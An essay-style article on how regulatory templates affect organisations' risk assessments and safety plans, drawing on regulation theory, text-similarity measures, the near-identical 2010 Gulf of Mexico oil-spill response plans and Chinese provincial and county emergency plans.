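# Effects of standardised regulatory templates on organisations' risk assessments and safety plans

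## What a regulatory template is and how its effects can be measured

A regulatory template is a form, outline, model text or checklist that an authority issues or accepts and that fixes what a risk assessment or safety plan contains. Templates appear where the law requires organisations to assess their own risks and write down how they will control them. Offshore oil companies, Chinese counties, American towns, small food businesses, nuclear operators and large banks all write such documents, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have more recently started to do so.

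A common complaint about templates is that they lead to near-identical plans with little thought in them. This combines two claims: that the documents are alike, and that they contain little site-specific analysis. Site-specific analysis is reasoning that depends on facts about a particular facility, place or firm and would be wrong or empty if applied to another. Boilerplate is text that could be moved to another organisation's plan unchanged. A plan may be mostly boilerplate and still contain all the analysis the site needs.

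### Why regulators ask firms to write their own plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted rules by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. A technology rule prescribes equipment or procedures. A performance rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to analyse its own risks and write its own plan, with safeguards it chooses itself. The rule usually lists what every plan must include, such as the hazards, the actions against them, monitoring, staff training and a way of revising the plan.

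The case for this approach rests on how hard it is for regulators to get information. A performance rule suits problems where the regulator can easily measure results, and a technology rule suits industries whose firms are similar and change slowly. Neither suits chemical accidents, because they are rare, no laboratory test can establish that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and the American workplace-safety rule on the subject covered more than 25,000 facilities of very different kinds. A firm knows its own equipment and staff better than an inspector can.

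Regulators ask for individual plans because sites differ, which is why critics object to templates. If thousands of different plants can all file the same plan, either the sites differ less than the regulator supposed and a uniform rule would have been cheaper, or the plans leave out the differences that justified asking for individual plans.

Coglianese and Lazer also modelled the firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *E(M)* the payoff the firm expects from carrying out the resulting plan, and *P* the expected penalty for having no plan. Without a penalty, the firm plans only if *E(M)* exceeds *C*. With one, it plans if *P* exceeds *C* − *E(M)*. They thought that in the most common case neither planning nor carrying out the plan pays for itself, so the regulator has to enforce both. A firm in that position wants the cheapest document that will avoid the penalty. If the inspector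 cannot tell real analysis from an imitation, the firm can submit an imitation, which a template makes cheaper to produce. The template also makes honest planning cheaper, so the model alone does not show which effect is larger.

Regulators tend to introduce templates because a duty to plan is hard to enforce on its own. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies and procedures, which left firms and inspectors unsure what counted. Coglianese and Lazer pointed out that inspectors would struggle to apply such a vague standard consistently, and that some may interpret it in the firm's favour. Very detailed criteria are clearer, but they remove the flexibility that made the approach attractive. Regulators often compromise by combining a general rule with detailed guidance.

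Standard documents also have practical advantages. An official who reads hundreds of plans can find the same item in the same place, compare firms and notice gaps. A small business with no risk specialist gets a starting point. Review is also faster, which matters when there are few officials. Around 2002, officials at the US Department of Agriculture's two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need up to five more years to review every food-safety plan in their charge.

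Organisations may not write thoughtful plans without a template either. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, warned that requiring or encouraging firms to manage their own environmental risks does not always change much, with or without a standard form. The fair comparison is between the plans organisations write with a template and the plans the same organisations would have written without one.

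### Forms of template, from headings to safe harbours

Templates differ greatly in how much they prescribe. The loosest only list required headings. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including initial startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, but leaves the steps to the plant. UK government guidance on military hazard logs, which are running records of a system's dangers, similarly divided the log into parts, including a statement of the current risk class and a journal of entries.

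A prescribed method goes further by fixing the order of the reasoning. *CAP 760* (2010), guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has seven steps: describe the system, identify hazards and their consequences, estimate severity, estimate likelihood, evaluate the risk, set mitigations and safety requirements, and assemble the evidence in a safety case (a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe). Two operators who follow these steps honestly should produce documents with the same structure but different contents.

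Model text is a specimen plan that an authority or trade body publishes and each organisation adapts or copies unchanged. A fill-in form gives organisations only blanks to complete, so a two-line blank limits the analysis to two lines.

At the far end of the range, using the standard text counts as compliance, an arrangement often called a safe harbour. Any departure from the text then carries a legal risk that using it does not. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on seafood comes close to this. A firm that follows it will probably have an acceptable plan, while a firm that prefers other controls must show scientifically that they are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warned that such guidance, though legally voluntary, can become binding in practice.

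Legal protection can encourage standard wording even where no authority has written any, because lawyers have little reason to change wording that works. Since 2005, American listed companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, argued that these passages may qualify as the "meaningful cautionary language" that protects a company's forward-looking statements in court.

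### Theories that predict sameness

Sociologists of organisations had reasons to expect uniform plans long before anyone compared the texts by computer. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three mechanisms that make organisations in one field grow alike, a tendency they called isomorphism. The first is coercion by the state or by others the organisation depends on. The second is imitation under uncertainty, as when managers who do not know what a good plan looks like copy one that has already been approved. The third is professional norms, which spread through shared training, associations and job changes, so that risk managers in rival firms use the same categories. A regulatory template is a clear case of coercion, but the other two mechanisms can make plans alike without one. They also suggest that plans will be similar even where a template leaves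 large gaps, because firms will copy there as well.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) deals with a different gap, between the document and the work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures that outsiders consider proper in order to gain legitimacy and resources. When the formal structure fits daily work badly, managers keep the two apart and avoid inspecting either closely, a practice known as decoupling. A plant may therefore have a polished safety plan but run on habit, or file an empty plan despite having skilled staff and sound practice.

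Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), studied plans for events with which the planners had almost no experience: recovery after nuclear war, evacuation around a nuclear plant on Long Island, and the clean-up of a very large oil spill at sea. He called them fantasy documents. An organisation under pressure to show that it can control a danger likens it to something it already knows how to manage. It treats evacuation after a reactor accident as heavy traffic, and a huge oil spill as a larger version of a small one. The resulting plan makes the organisation look competent at something it does not know how to do, and serves more to persuade the public and the regulator than to guide anyone's actions.

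Clarke's explanation of fantasy documents does not depend on templates, and such a document can be unique and full of local detail. On his account, plans should be weakest where organisations have the least experience, whatever the format. DiMaggio and Powell's account is about similarity between organisations and supports no definite conclusion about the quality of what they share, since a field can converge on a good method as easily as on a bad one.

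### Other reasons why plans look alike

Plans may also look alike because the dangers are alike. Two refrigerated warehouses with the same ammonia plant ought to list many of the same hazards. The American risk disclosures offer some evidence that text written under a common heading can reflect a firm's actual risks. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), by Campbell and colleagues, found that firms facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that the type of risk they faced determined how much of the text dealt with it. On that evidence, firms with similar risks would write similar sections even if none of them copied.

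Shared consultants are another possible source of repeated text, since a contractor with forty clients can reuse the same paragraph for each. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the English judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases completely ineffective. The inspector objected chiefly that staff who take no part in writing a safety case will not use it, a problem that would remain even if consultants wrote every document from scratch.

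If reviewers don't read plans closely, an organisation gains nothing from careful work. Department of Agriculture staff examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations at 44, in 42 cases because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Government inspectors had been present at such plants all along, but they could judge only whether a plant carried out its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* describes a butcher whose inspectors missed two defects in his food-safety plan. The plan included physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled and left out the bought-in products whose mishandling caused an outbreak.

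The safety case for RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, suggests that generic analysis can arise without a fill-in template. The aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but nobody who flew or serviced the aircraft at its home base had contributed, and 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or without proper mitigation. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* attributes the result to a general belief that the aircraft was safe, which reduced the analysis to paperwork.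 In *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the review, Haddon-Cave also pointed to shrinking resources and rising demands. None of these causes involves a fill-in template. The evidence is mixed, however, because Haddon-Cave also complained that military safety cases in general tended to follow "the same, repetitive, mechanical format".

Plans may be similar because organisations used the same template, hired the same consultants or face similar hazards. If the template is the cause, plans should become more alike after the authority issues it, especially in the parts it covers. If consultants are the cause, plans written by the same consultant should be the most alike. If hazards are the cause, plans for unlike sites should differ even under the same template. Few studies have data good enough for all of these comparisons, and many have only the plans as they stood at one date.

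### Measuring likeness

Structural similarity is the degree to which documents share headings, order and required elements. It is easy to count but is the least informative measure here, because a template with compulsory headings automatically raises it. A high score may mean only that the organisations followed the template.

Textual similarity is the extent to which documents share wording. Suppose that two plans have 400 sentences each and 360 in common. Then 360/400, or 90%, of each plan is common text. The Jaccard similarity instead divides the number of shared sentences by the number of distinct sentences in the two plans: 360/(400 + 400 − 360) = 360/440, or about 82%. "90% identical" and "82% similar" can therefore describe the same pair of plans.

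Small choices of method can change the results considerably. Suppose 40 of those 360 sentences differ only in the facility's name. A program that accepts only exact matches will find 320 shared sentences, and the Jaccard figure will drop to 320/480, or 67%, even though neither plan contains any new analysis. To reduce this effect, analysts can replace names with a neutral marker first, or compare short runs of words instead of whole sentences.

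The larger difficulty is interpreting the 40 sentences that really are different. They may contain only names and telephone numbers, or they may model the site, showing where a leaking tank would drain, how long the nearest crew needs to arrive, and which valve the operators cannot reach in a fire. Similarity is 90% in either case. When investigators found in 2010 that oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico were largely identical, they established the extent of the copying, but showing that analysis was missing required separate evidence from the plans' contents.

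Documents with little wording in common can still have the same content, since two consultants can put the same empty advice into different words. To catch paraphrase, researchers turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and compute the cosine of the angle between two documents' lists, which approaches 1 as the meanings converge. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment*, collected AI policies from 130 American universities and compared the separate policies of eight business schools with those of their parent universities. The school's policy closely matched the university's only at Berkeley and Northwestern. They did not test the effect of a template, but the method would also work on safety plans. However, documents on the same subject tend to score as similar whether or not anyone copied, and a sentence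 stating that a barrier will hold can score as very similar to one stating that it will not.

### Measuring specific content

A different approach is to count the details in a text that are specific to the organisation that wrote it. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) does this for the risk sections of American annual reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had complained that many of these sections were generic. One of its reviewers told a building-materials company that a remark about its pension assets was "too broad and generic" and that he could not see why the risk was specific to that company.

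To calculate their measure, Specificity, the researchers used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, sums of money, percentages, dates and times in a text, then divided the total by the number of words. A sentence about dependence on Microsoft in China contains two such items, but would contain none if it referred to "one supplier" in "one segment" instead. The researchers checked the software by having accounting students rate how specific a sample of the texts was. Across 94 ratings, the correlation with the software's results was 0.51, which means the measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings.

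The main sample contained 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. The risk sections averaged about five specific words or phrases per hundred words, fewer than the rest of the report. Over the period, while the SEC was pressing for more detail, companies wrote longer risk sections, but the number of specific words and phrases grew more slowly than the total word count.

Hope and colleagues then tested whether specific disclosures were useful to investors and analysts. They measured how far each share price moved, up or down, in the three days around the filing, after allowing for the market and about twenty other characteristics of the firm and its report. A rise of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, a detectable but small effect against the average movement of 4%. They found no relationship between the 2006 scores and price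 movements in 2001–04, before the SEC required these sections, which makes it less likely that the scores reflected some lasting trait of the firms. A second test used 627 observations of firms covered by Morgan Stanley's analysts, who gave optimistic and pessimistic valuations for each share. The gap between the two valuations reliably predicted later surprises only for firms with highly specific disclosures.

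These results suggest that generic risk text is less useful to readers, but they concern investors and apply to safety only by analogy. Two findings also limit the measure. Sums of money and dates contributed most to the market effect, while names of people, places and organisations, taken together, had no statistically significant effect. Firms that spent heavily on research also wrote less specific sections, apparently to keep information from competitors, so a generic public document may leave out analysis the firm has done.

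Specificity can mislead because a contact list can score three times as high as an analysis of a hazard. Assume that the two 400-sentence plans have 8,000 words each. If the 40 distinctive sentences are a contact list, each with a person, an organisation and a town, they contribute 120 items and add 0.015 to the score. If they explain how a spill would run downhill to a particular drain, with one place name each, they contribute 40 items and add 0.005.

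To score a plan's quality, researchers list the elements a good plan should have, such as a map of the hazards, an estimate of losses or a named person responsible for each action, and trained readers mark which ones appear. The method has been used longest on local disaster-mitigation plans in the United States. It measures content better than any count of shared sentences, provided that the readers grade how well a plan treats each element. If they record only whether an element is present, one vague sentence under a heading scores the same as ten pages of modelling. The list also tends to come from the same rules as the template, so an organisation will score well just for filling in every box.

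## Oil-spill response plans in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven workers. Oil was still flowing into the sea on 15 June, when a subcommittee of the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce questioned senior executives of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The committee had just obtained the five companies' oil-spill response plans for the Gulf. Each plan was more than 500 pages long and covered whom to call after a spill, which boats and chemicals to use, and how to protect the coast and its wildlife. The hearing transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013), is the main evidence of what the plans had in common and how the companies explained it.

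### Shared text and shared mistakes

In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey (D-Mass.) at Oil CEO Hearing*, Edward Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told the executives that their plans had covers of different colours but that the content was "ninety percent identical". He did not say how he arrived at that figure. He may have meant shared sentences, shared topics or a general impression, so the figure is weak evidence of how similar the plans were.

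The passages that members read out are better evidence of copying. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, compared BP's and ExxonMobil's plans for a spill that nobody could shut off from the facility or by remote control. Each company would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". The two passages were almost identical apart from the company's name, and Waxman said that Chevron and ConocoPhillips had the same text. Shell had not given the committee its plan for controlling a well. The shared passage could apply to any well and would not help an engineer deal with a leak a mile underwater.

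Four of the five plans, those of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, although no walrus has lived in the Gulf for millions of years. The BP, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips plans also gave a telephone number for Dr Lutz, a wildlife expert who had died in 2005, four years before the companies filed the plans. The Associated Press reported lower counts in *Lawmakers says oil company spill response plans have same flaws as BP's*, with walruses in three plans and the dead expert in two. Markey had said that three companies *besides* BP listed walruses and that two *other* plans listed the expert, so the agency probably left BP out of both counts. His questions to the executives later in the hearing support the higher figures.

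Markey's staff published more faults in the plans ten days later. According to the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses* (2010), the plans gave a defunct Japanese web address for the corporation that was supposed to provide equipment, and they contained no spill scenario based on a leak below the surface or on deepwater drilling. The missing scenario matters far more than the references to walruses or an easily corrected telephone number, because without it the plans had no analysis of the kind of accident that happened.

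The plans differed in places. Bart Stupak, who chaired the committee's investigations panel, found that ExxonMobil's plan had a 40-page appendix on the media, including 13 press releases drafted in advance. The other companies had short sections on the subject. He contrasted the appendix with the plan's five pages on protecting natural resources and nine on removing oil. The comparison is a little unfair, because other sections of such a plan also deal with the oil, including those on dispersants, burning and wildlife. But the appendix suggests that ExxonMobil could write detailed material of its own when it considered a subject important.

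### From the federal rule to the finished plan

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required these plans. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that then regulated offshore drilling, proposed rules to implement the act in *Response Plans for Facilities Seaward of the Coast Line* and issued the final version in March 1997. The rules form Part 254 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations (30 CFR Part 254). They are a clear case of management-based regulation, but they also require the agency to approve each plan.

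The rule itself prescribes fairly little about the document. The section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *How must I format my response plan?* requires an introduction, an emergency action plan and appendices on equipment, contracts, the worst-case spill, dispersants, burning oil at sea, and training. A company may use another format if it adds a table showing where each required part is. It may also use different contents if it can show that they would prepare the company for a spill at least as well.

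The Minerals Management Service (MMS) supplied the detail in a series of notices. *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006), the notice in force when the companies filed their plans, set out 22 numbered sections and ten appendices. Section 9 covered technical experts, section 11 the natural resources at risk and Appendix H the worst case. MMS "encouraged" companies to follow this numbering and accepted other numbering on the same condition that the rule set. It also tried to prevent empty plans by telling companies not to submit spill-response contractors' manuals as a substitute for their own organising and planning.

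Other parts of the notice made generic text more likely. MMS asked companies to "briefly describe the general procedures" they had developed for stopping a leak at its source, but it listed seven topics to cover on chemical dispersants, including toxicity, effectiveness and conditions for use. MMS may have asked for less detail on stopping leaks because other federal rules dealt with preventing blowouts. Even so, a company that wrote two vague sentences on controlling an undersea well had done roughly what MMS asked.

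The notice also set the geographic scale of the analysis. MMS encouraged each company to write one regional plan for all its facilities in the Gulf, which the company could then cite in applications to drill new wells. In waters where drilling could affect Florida, however, a company had to write a plan for the site or, with MMS's permission, for a small group of neighbouring leases. Only these smaller plans needed an appendix on local currents and weather. Much of the site-specific analysis was therefore missing because the regulator had not asked for it.

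Companies had to use an official method to calculate their worst-case scenarios. The Minerals Management Service (MMS)'s *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2002), an earlier version of the notice, added guidance on calculating the volume of oil. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told Stupak that his company's plan included its scenario because MMS and the Coast Guard "require us to calculate using their methodologies".

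Much of the wording came from The Response Group, a Texas contractor. Its copyright line appears on the pages of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009). BP also used the firm to forecast where spilled oil would drift. The cover of ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) credits the firm with developing the plan. Waxman said the firm had written all five plans, but the cover of Shell Offshore's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2010) credits it only with the graphics.

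After MMS approved a plan, the company had to review it at least every two years and either send the agency any changes or confirm in writing that there were none. BP first issued its plan in December 2000 and revised it in June 2009. Under the two-year requirement, someone at BP should have looked through the list of experts at least once between Dr Lutz's death and that revision.

### What the plans promised and what happened

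Waxman read out the size of spill that each company claimed it could handle. BP claimed 250,000 barrels a day, Chevron and Shell each claimed more than 200,000, and ExxonMobil claimed more than 150,000. On the day of the hearing, members put the flow from Macondo at up to 40,000 barrels a day, less than a sixth of BP's figure. BP was capturing about 15,000 barrels a day, and oil was reaching the shore.

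Stupak asked Tillerson how ExxonMobil could manage a spill four times the size of BP's with the same equipment contractor. Tillerson conceded that companies were "not well equipped" for such events and said they therefore concentrated on prevention. He denied that the plan had promised anything more. The plan committed the company to respond "to the maximum extent practicable", and the permit did not guarantee that oil would stay off the coast.

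This defence may be legally sound, but it changes what the worst-case figure means. Waxman had taken the figure as a statement of the company's capacity, as most readers would. By Tillerson's account, the company calculated it because it was required to, and had not committed to recovering any particular amount of oil. If so, the plan contains a large, reassuring number that nobody could hold the company to, which makes it close to what Lee Clarke called a fantasy document.

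The worst-case figures were among the few things that varied from company to company, but they seem to have had little effect on the response arrangements. All five companies relied on the Marine Spill Response Corporation for equipment and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. If the figures had guided the planning, a company with a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day would presumably have arranged for more equipment and dispersant than a company with a worst case of 150,000. The experience at Macondo makes it hard to believe that the shared stock would have been enough for the largest of these spills.

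Lamar McKay, the president of BP America, gave a more favourable account. He called the work on the water "pretty effective" and said the response plans had been its foundation. The response had failed to stop the flow, but that problem went beyond the wording of any plan. When a member asked the other executives whether they knew of a method BP had not tried, none could offer one. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips said the industry needed to spend money on technology to contain a runaway well at the seabed. According to Markey, the five companies had spent $39 billion in three years looking for oil and gas, while their average spending on research into safety, accident prevention and spill response was $20 million a year.

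A company that wrote its own plan instead of using a template might have discovered earlier that the equipment needed to close a well after a deepwater blowout did not exist, because it would have had to explain each step of the response. But analysis of a particular well can be as uninformative as a regional template. Markey's office reported that BP's plan for the Macondo well said even a worst-case spill would cause almost no environmental harm.

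### Template, contractor or reviewer

The opening sentences of three of the plans help to separate the regulator's influence from the contractor's. Each plan begins with a quick guide for staff. In its 2006 notice MMS had asked for "a concise set of easy-to-follow instructions" on the actions to take and the people to notify. BP, ExxonMobil and Shell all used that phrase. Shell Offshore then carried on in nearly the agency's own words. BP and ExxonMobil departed from the agency's wording but not from each other's, in a sentence of nearly fifty words where only the company's name differs. The shared phrase must come from the template, and the rest of the long sentence almost certainly comes from The Response Group. (BP's "concise" guide was 116 pages long.)

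The errors follow a similar pattern.

| Company | Walruses | Dead expert | Role of The Response Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Yes | Yes | Copyright holder |
| ExxonMobil | Yes | Yes | Developer of the plan |
| ConocoPhillips | Yes | Yes | Author, according to Waxman |
| Chevron | Yes | No | Author, according to Waxman |
| Shell | No | No | Graphics, according to the cover |

Shell's plan did not mention walruses, although Shell wrote it under the same rule and notice as the other companies. This suggests that the template alone does not explain why walruses appeared in other plans. ExxonMobil's and Chevron's plans both mentioned them on page 11-6. The agency assigns the number 11 to the section on natural resources, but the matching page within that section suggests that the two plans shared a master text. However, five plans are a small sample, and Shell may have removed some mistakes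 before the committee saw its plan. The plan's pages give an effective date in March, but its cover is dated June 2010, after the blowout.

Tillerson said that the walruses came from a larger study of marine mammals used in preparing regional plans, and that many such studies were part of environmental statements that MMS itself put together. John Watson of Chevron said that his company had followed the agency's guidelines. The study may well be the source of the walruses, but it does not explain why nobody removed them from a plan for the Gulf, where both men accepted that they did not belong.

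The template probably still helped the contractor, because when every customer needs the same 22 sections in the same order, a consultant can write most of them once and sell them several times. The plans alone cannot show how large this effect was. There is also no obvious earlier period for comparison, since the Minerals Management Service's *NTL No. 98-30*, a notice that took effect in 1999, replaced guidance letters going back to 1989. The exception for Florida would allow a better test. If the regional format was the problem, plans for the waters affecting Florida should contain more local analysis than the same companies' plans for the rest of the Gulf, even where the same contractor wrote both.

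These large companies were drilling in the same sea for the same product, so similar hazards explain some, but not all, of the likeness between their plans. However, they claimed to differ a great deal in how they designed wells. Tillerson said that ExxonMobil would have used a different arrangement of steel pipe and a different cement at Macondo, and run more tests before going ahead. Watson said that Chevron would not have built the well as BP did. The passage on uncontrolled wells that their companies shared with BP includes none of this engineering. Waxman told the executives that he would have found their assurances more convincing if their response plans had not been virtually identical to BP's.

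Reviewers missed errors that were already in the plans they received. Anyone who knew the Gulf and read section 11 would have noticed the walruses, and an official comparing two of the plans would have noticed the repeated text. The companies' own staff had the same opportunity every two years. Neither group had much reason to look closely, because the notice concentrated on whether each item was present and easy to find, and a copied section meets that test as well as an original one.

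### The case for similar plans

Tillerson did not dispute that the plans were alike. He said the companies shared boats, booms and skimmers, and their plans looked the same because "they call upon the same resources to respond". He thought the industry should have a single plan, since it made no difference whose well was leaking. The Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010) reported a similar argument from Parker Griffith, a Republican congressman from Alabama, who suggested that hospital emergency rooms across the country probably also have similar plans for medical crises.

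This is a good argument for much of the content, and the sections on command, equipment and dispersants ought to be alike. Any one company rarely has a large spill, so five separate fleets would stand idle most of the time. Common procedures also let strangers work together. MMS required every company to organise its response team according to the National Incident Management System, the federal government's standard structure for emergencies. McKay said that some 150 companies were working on the Macondo spill. If each had arrived with its own chain of command and job titles, the response would have been slower.

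If the companies need only one plan, there is little point in making each of them file 500 pages. A common plan for the Gulf, with a short supplement from each company on its own wells, would be easier to check, and reviewers could spend their time on the parts that differ. It would also show that five companies were counting on the same equipment. Each plan listed the boats and chemicals as available to that company, but they would not be if two wells blew out at the same time. Mike Doyle, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, told the hearing that, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government could not have handled a second spill at the time. Firms in any industry take on this risk when they share a contractor, including AI companies that use the same outside testers.

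Griffith's comparison also leaves out how often the procedures are used. Emergency rooms use theirs every day and soon find out which ones don't work. The oil companies had almost no experience of a large deepwater blowout, so they could not correct their plans through routine use. Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the committee and generally a defender of the industry, agreed with Waxman that a "cookie-cutter" document was not a solution. He said the real contingency plan had been to hope that the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency, would work.

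### The rules since 2010

Markey introduced a bill that would have required companies to submit new plans within six months, with worst-case scenarios that accounted for deep water and undersea leaks, and drilling operators to show that they could carry out their plans. The government instead made its main changes through guidance. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over the oversight of spill plans from MMS, replaced the 2006 notice with *Guidance to Owners and Operators of Offshore Facilities* (2012). The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Issues Notice to Lessees on Oil Spill Response Plans* reported that the new notice incorporated lessons from Deepwater Horizon, and that BSEE had used the same approach, working with companies individually, to approve nearly 80 regional plans since the spill.

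Work with individual companies could produce more specific plans. But BSEE presented the notice as a way to provide clarity and consistency, and consistent plans may be just as generic as the old ones. The regional plan also remained the basic unit. BSEE's web page for the notice, *NTL 2012-N06* (2012), lists it as active.

The regulation itself has changed much less. In its regulatory agenda, BSEE (2025) summarised Part 254 as requiring operators to write plans for a worst-case discharge and to keep their response equipment in optimal readiness. It announced plans to update the rule and noted that the last substantial update was 28 years old. The rule that governed BP's plan in 2010 was therefore still largely in place fifteen years after the spill. In August 2026, the Interior Department (2026) proposed revising its rules on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, with the stated aim of reducing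 unnecessary burdens, and listed Part 254 among the regulations affected. It set a deadline of 5 October 2026 for public comments.

No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of plans from before and after 2010. The 80 approvals show that companies rewrote or resubmitted their documents, but not how much of the new text deals with particular wells or is still shared between companies.

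## Emergency plans of Chinese provinces and counties

China has far more plans to compare than the five from the Gulf of Mexico. *Policy implementation challenges and the ritualization of public health emergency plans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites official figures showing that China had more than 7.8 million emergency plans by 2019, and that organisations wrote or revised over two million of them that year.

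*Research progress and application of emergency plans in China* (Xiong, Lv and colleagues, 2023) traces the rapid growth of the country's emergency plan system to the SARS epidemic of 2003. In July of that year the office of the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a working group on emergency plans. Governments had largely finished a first set by 2005, and a national general plan followed in 2006. The number of plans grew quickly because each level of government needs several. A county has a general plan, special plans for particular types of emergency, and further plans from its departments. The province and city above it and the townships below it have their own sets. Companies, public institutions and village committees also write plans.

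### From the national outline to the township

Xiong and colleagues describe China's emergency planning system as top-down, in contrast to the American one, which grew from the bottom up. The national general plan begins with general principles, then covers organisation and duties, operations (warning, response and recovery), resources, and supervision, and ends with supplementary rules and an appendix of contacts. Lower-level governments use much the same outline. Some cite official guidance meant for a higher level. For example, the fire plan of Rongjiang county in Guizhou province, *榕江县火灾事故应急预案* (2024), lists a framework guide for provincial general plans as one of its bases.

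Two forest-fire plans from different provinces each have nine chapters on the same subjects in the same order. One is the Cangxi county government's *苍溪县森林火灾应急预案* (2021), from Sichuan. The other is the Meizhou forest-fire command's *梅州市森林火灾应急预案* (2025), a draft revision from a city in Guangdong. The second chapter of each sets the same five tasks: moving people to safety, fighting the fire, protecting important sites, moving important supplies and keeping public order. The differences are small, such as a section on firefighting aircraft in Meizhou's plan and one on weather services in Cangxi's. Neither government probably copied the other. Meizhou's drafters explain that they followed Guangdong's 2024 provincial plan, and Cangxi's plan presumably follows a similar one.

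Lower governments also take their rules on how to write plans from higher ones. Shanghai's emergency management bureau, in *《上海市突发事件应急预案管理实施办法（征求意见稿）》解读* (2024), said it had checked its draft rules against the national ones item by item and rearranged the articles to match. Shaanxi province's *陕西省突发事件应急预案管理办法* (2024) and Yuncheng city's *运城市突发事件应急预案管理实施办法* (2025) both repeat, character for character, the national aim of making plans more targeted, practical and workable. Uniform wording does no harm in procedural rules, but it shows that lower governments readily copy text from above, even text meant to make plans locally relevant.

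### What drafters must analyse and reviewers must check

The national rules on emergency plans are the State Council General Office's *突发事件应急预案管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Emergency Response Plans, 2024), issued on 31 January 2024 to replace the 2013 version. According to the Ministry of Emergency Management's *文字解读《突发事件应急预案管理办法》* (2024), work on the revision began in 2021, after a government reorganisation made the new ministry responsible for coordinating plans. Legislators then revised the parent statute, in a text dated 28 June 2024 that took effect on 1 November (Wei, 2024, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*).

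The Measures require three pieces of work before anyone drafts a plan. In the risk assessment, drafters identify what could happen, including knock-on disasters, and estimate how severe and widespread the harm could be. In the resource survey, they count the rescue teams, equipment and shelters in the area, find out what neighbouring areas could lend, and check the backup capacity of important infrastructure. In the case analysis, they reconstruct typical past emergencies and draw lessons for procedures and duties. UNEP's summary of the 2013 version, *Measures for the Administration of Emergency Response Plans*, shows that the risk assessment and the resource survey were already compulsory then. Missing local analysis therefore has a different explanation in a Chinese plan than in the Gulf plans, for which the American regulator had asked for little of it.

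Under the Measures, plans should also be more concrete at lower administrative levels. A national plan sets out principles, command arrangements and the grading of emergencies. A county plan should cover risk control, scene management and detailed working procedures, and a village plan should identify danger spots and the people responsible. Townships and villages may choose the form of their plans, and a business with a single, minor risk may omit parts of its plan.

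The requirements are weaker at the review stage. The Measures require reviewers to check whether a plan complies with the law, conforms to higher-level plans, has a clear structure and complete contents, assigns duties sensibly, contains workable measures, and has the agreement of those consulted. They do not require reviewers to check whether the plan follows from the risk assessment, or list the assessment among the papers that drafters must submit. A reviewer who knows nothing about the county can check legal compliance, conformity to higher-level plans and structure, but would find it much harder to judge whether the measures would work there.

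### Health plans of 31 provinces

*Evidence-based evaluation and optimization paths of public health emergency response plans* (Fan and Wang, 2025) compared the health-emergency plans of 31 provinces, including province-level cities such as Beijing, with the national plan. It reported an average structural similarity of 82.3% and an average score of 2.1 out of 5 for regional characteristics. These figures seem to confirm both parts of the complaint about templates, so it matters how Fan and Wang calculated them.

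Fan and Wang calculated similarity by chapter, not by sentence, as the percentage of top-level entries in the national plan that each province matched in name and core content. Hainan scored below 70% because it had merged chapters, such as those on response and recovery, so its score does not show how well its plan suits a tropical island. Zhejiang made a more useful change by dividing "cluster epidemics" into family and venue clusters, but this would barely affect its score.

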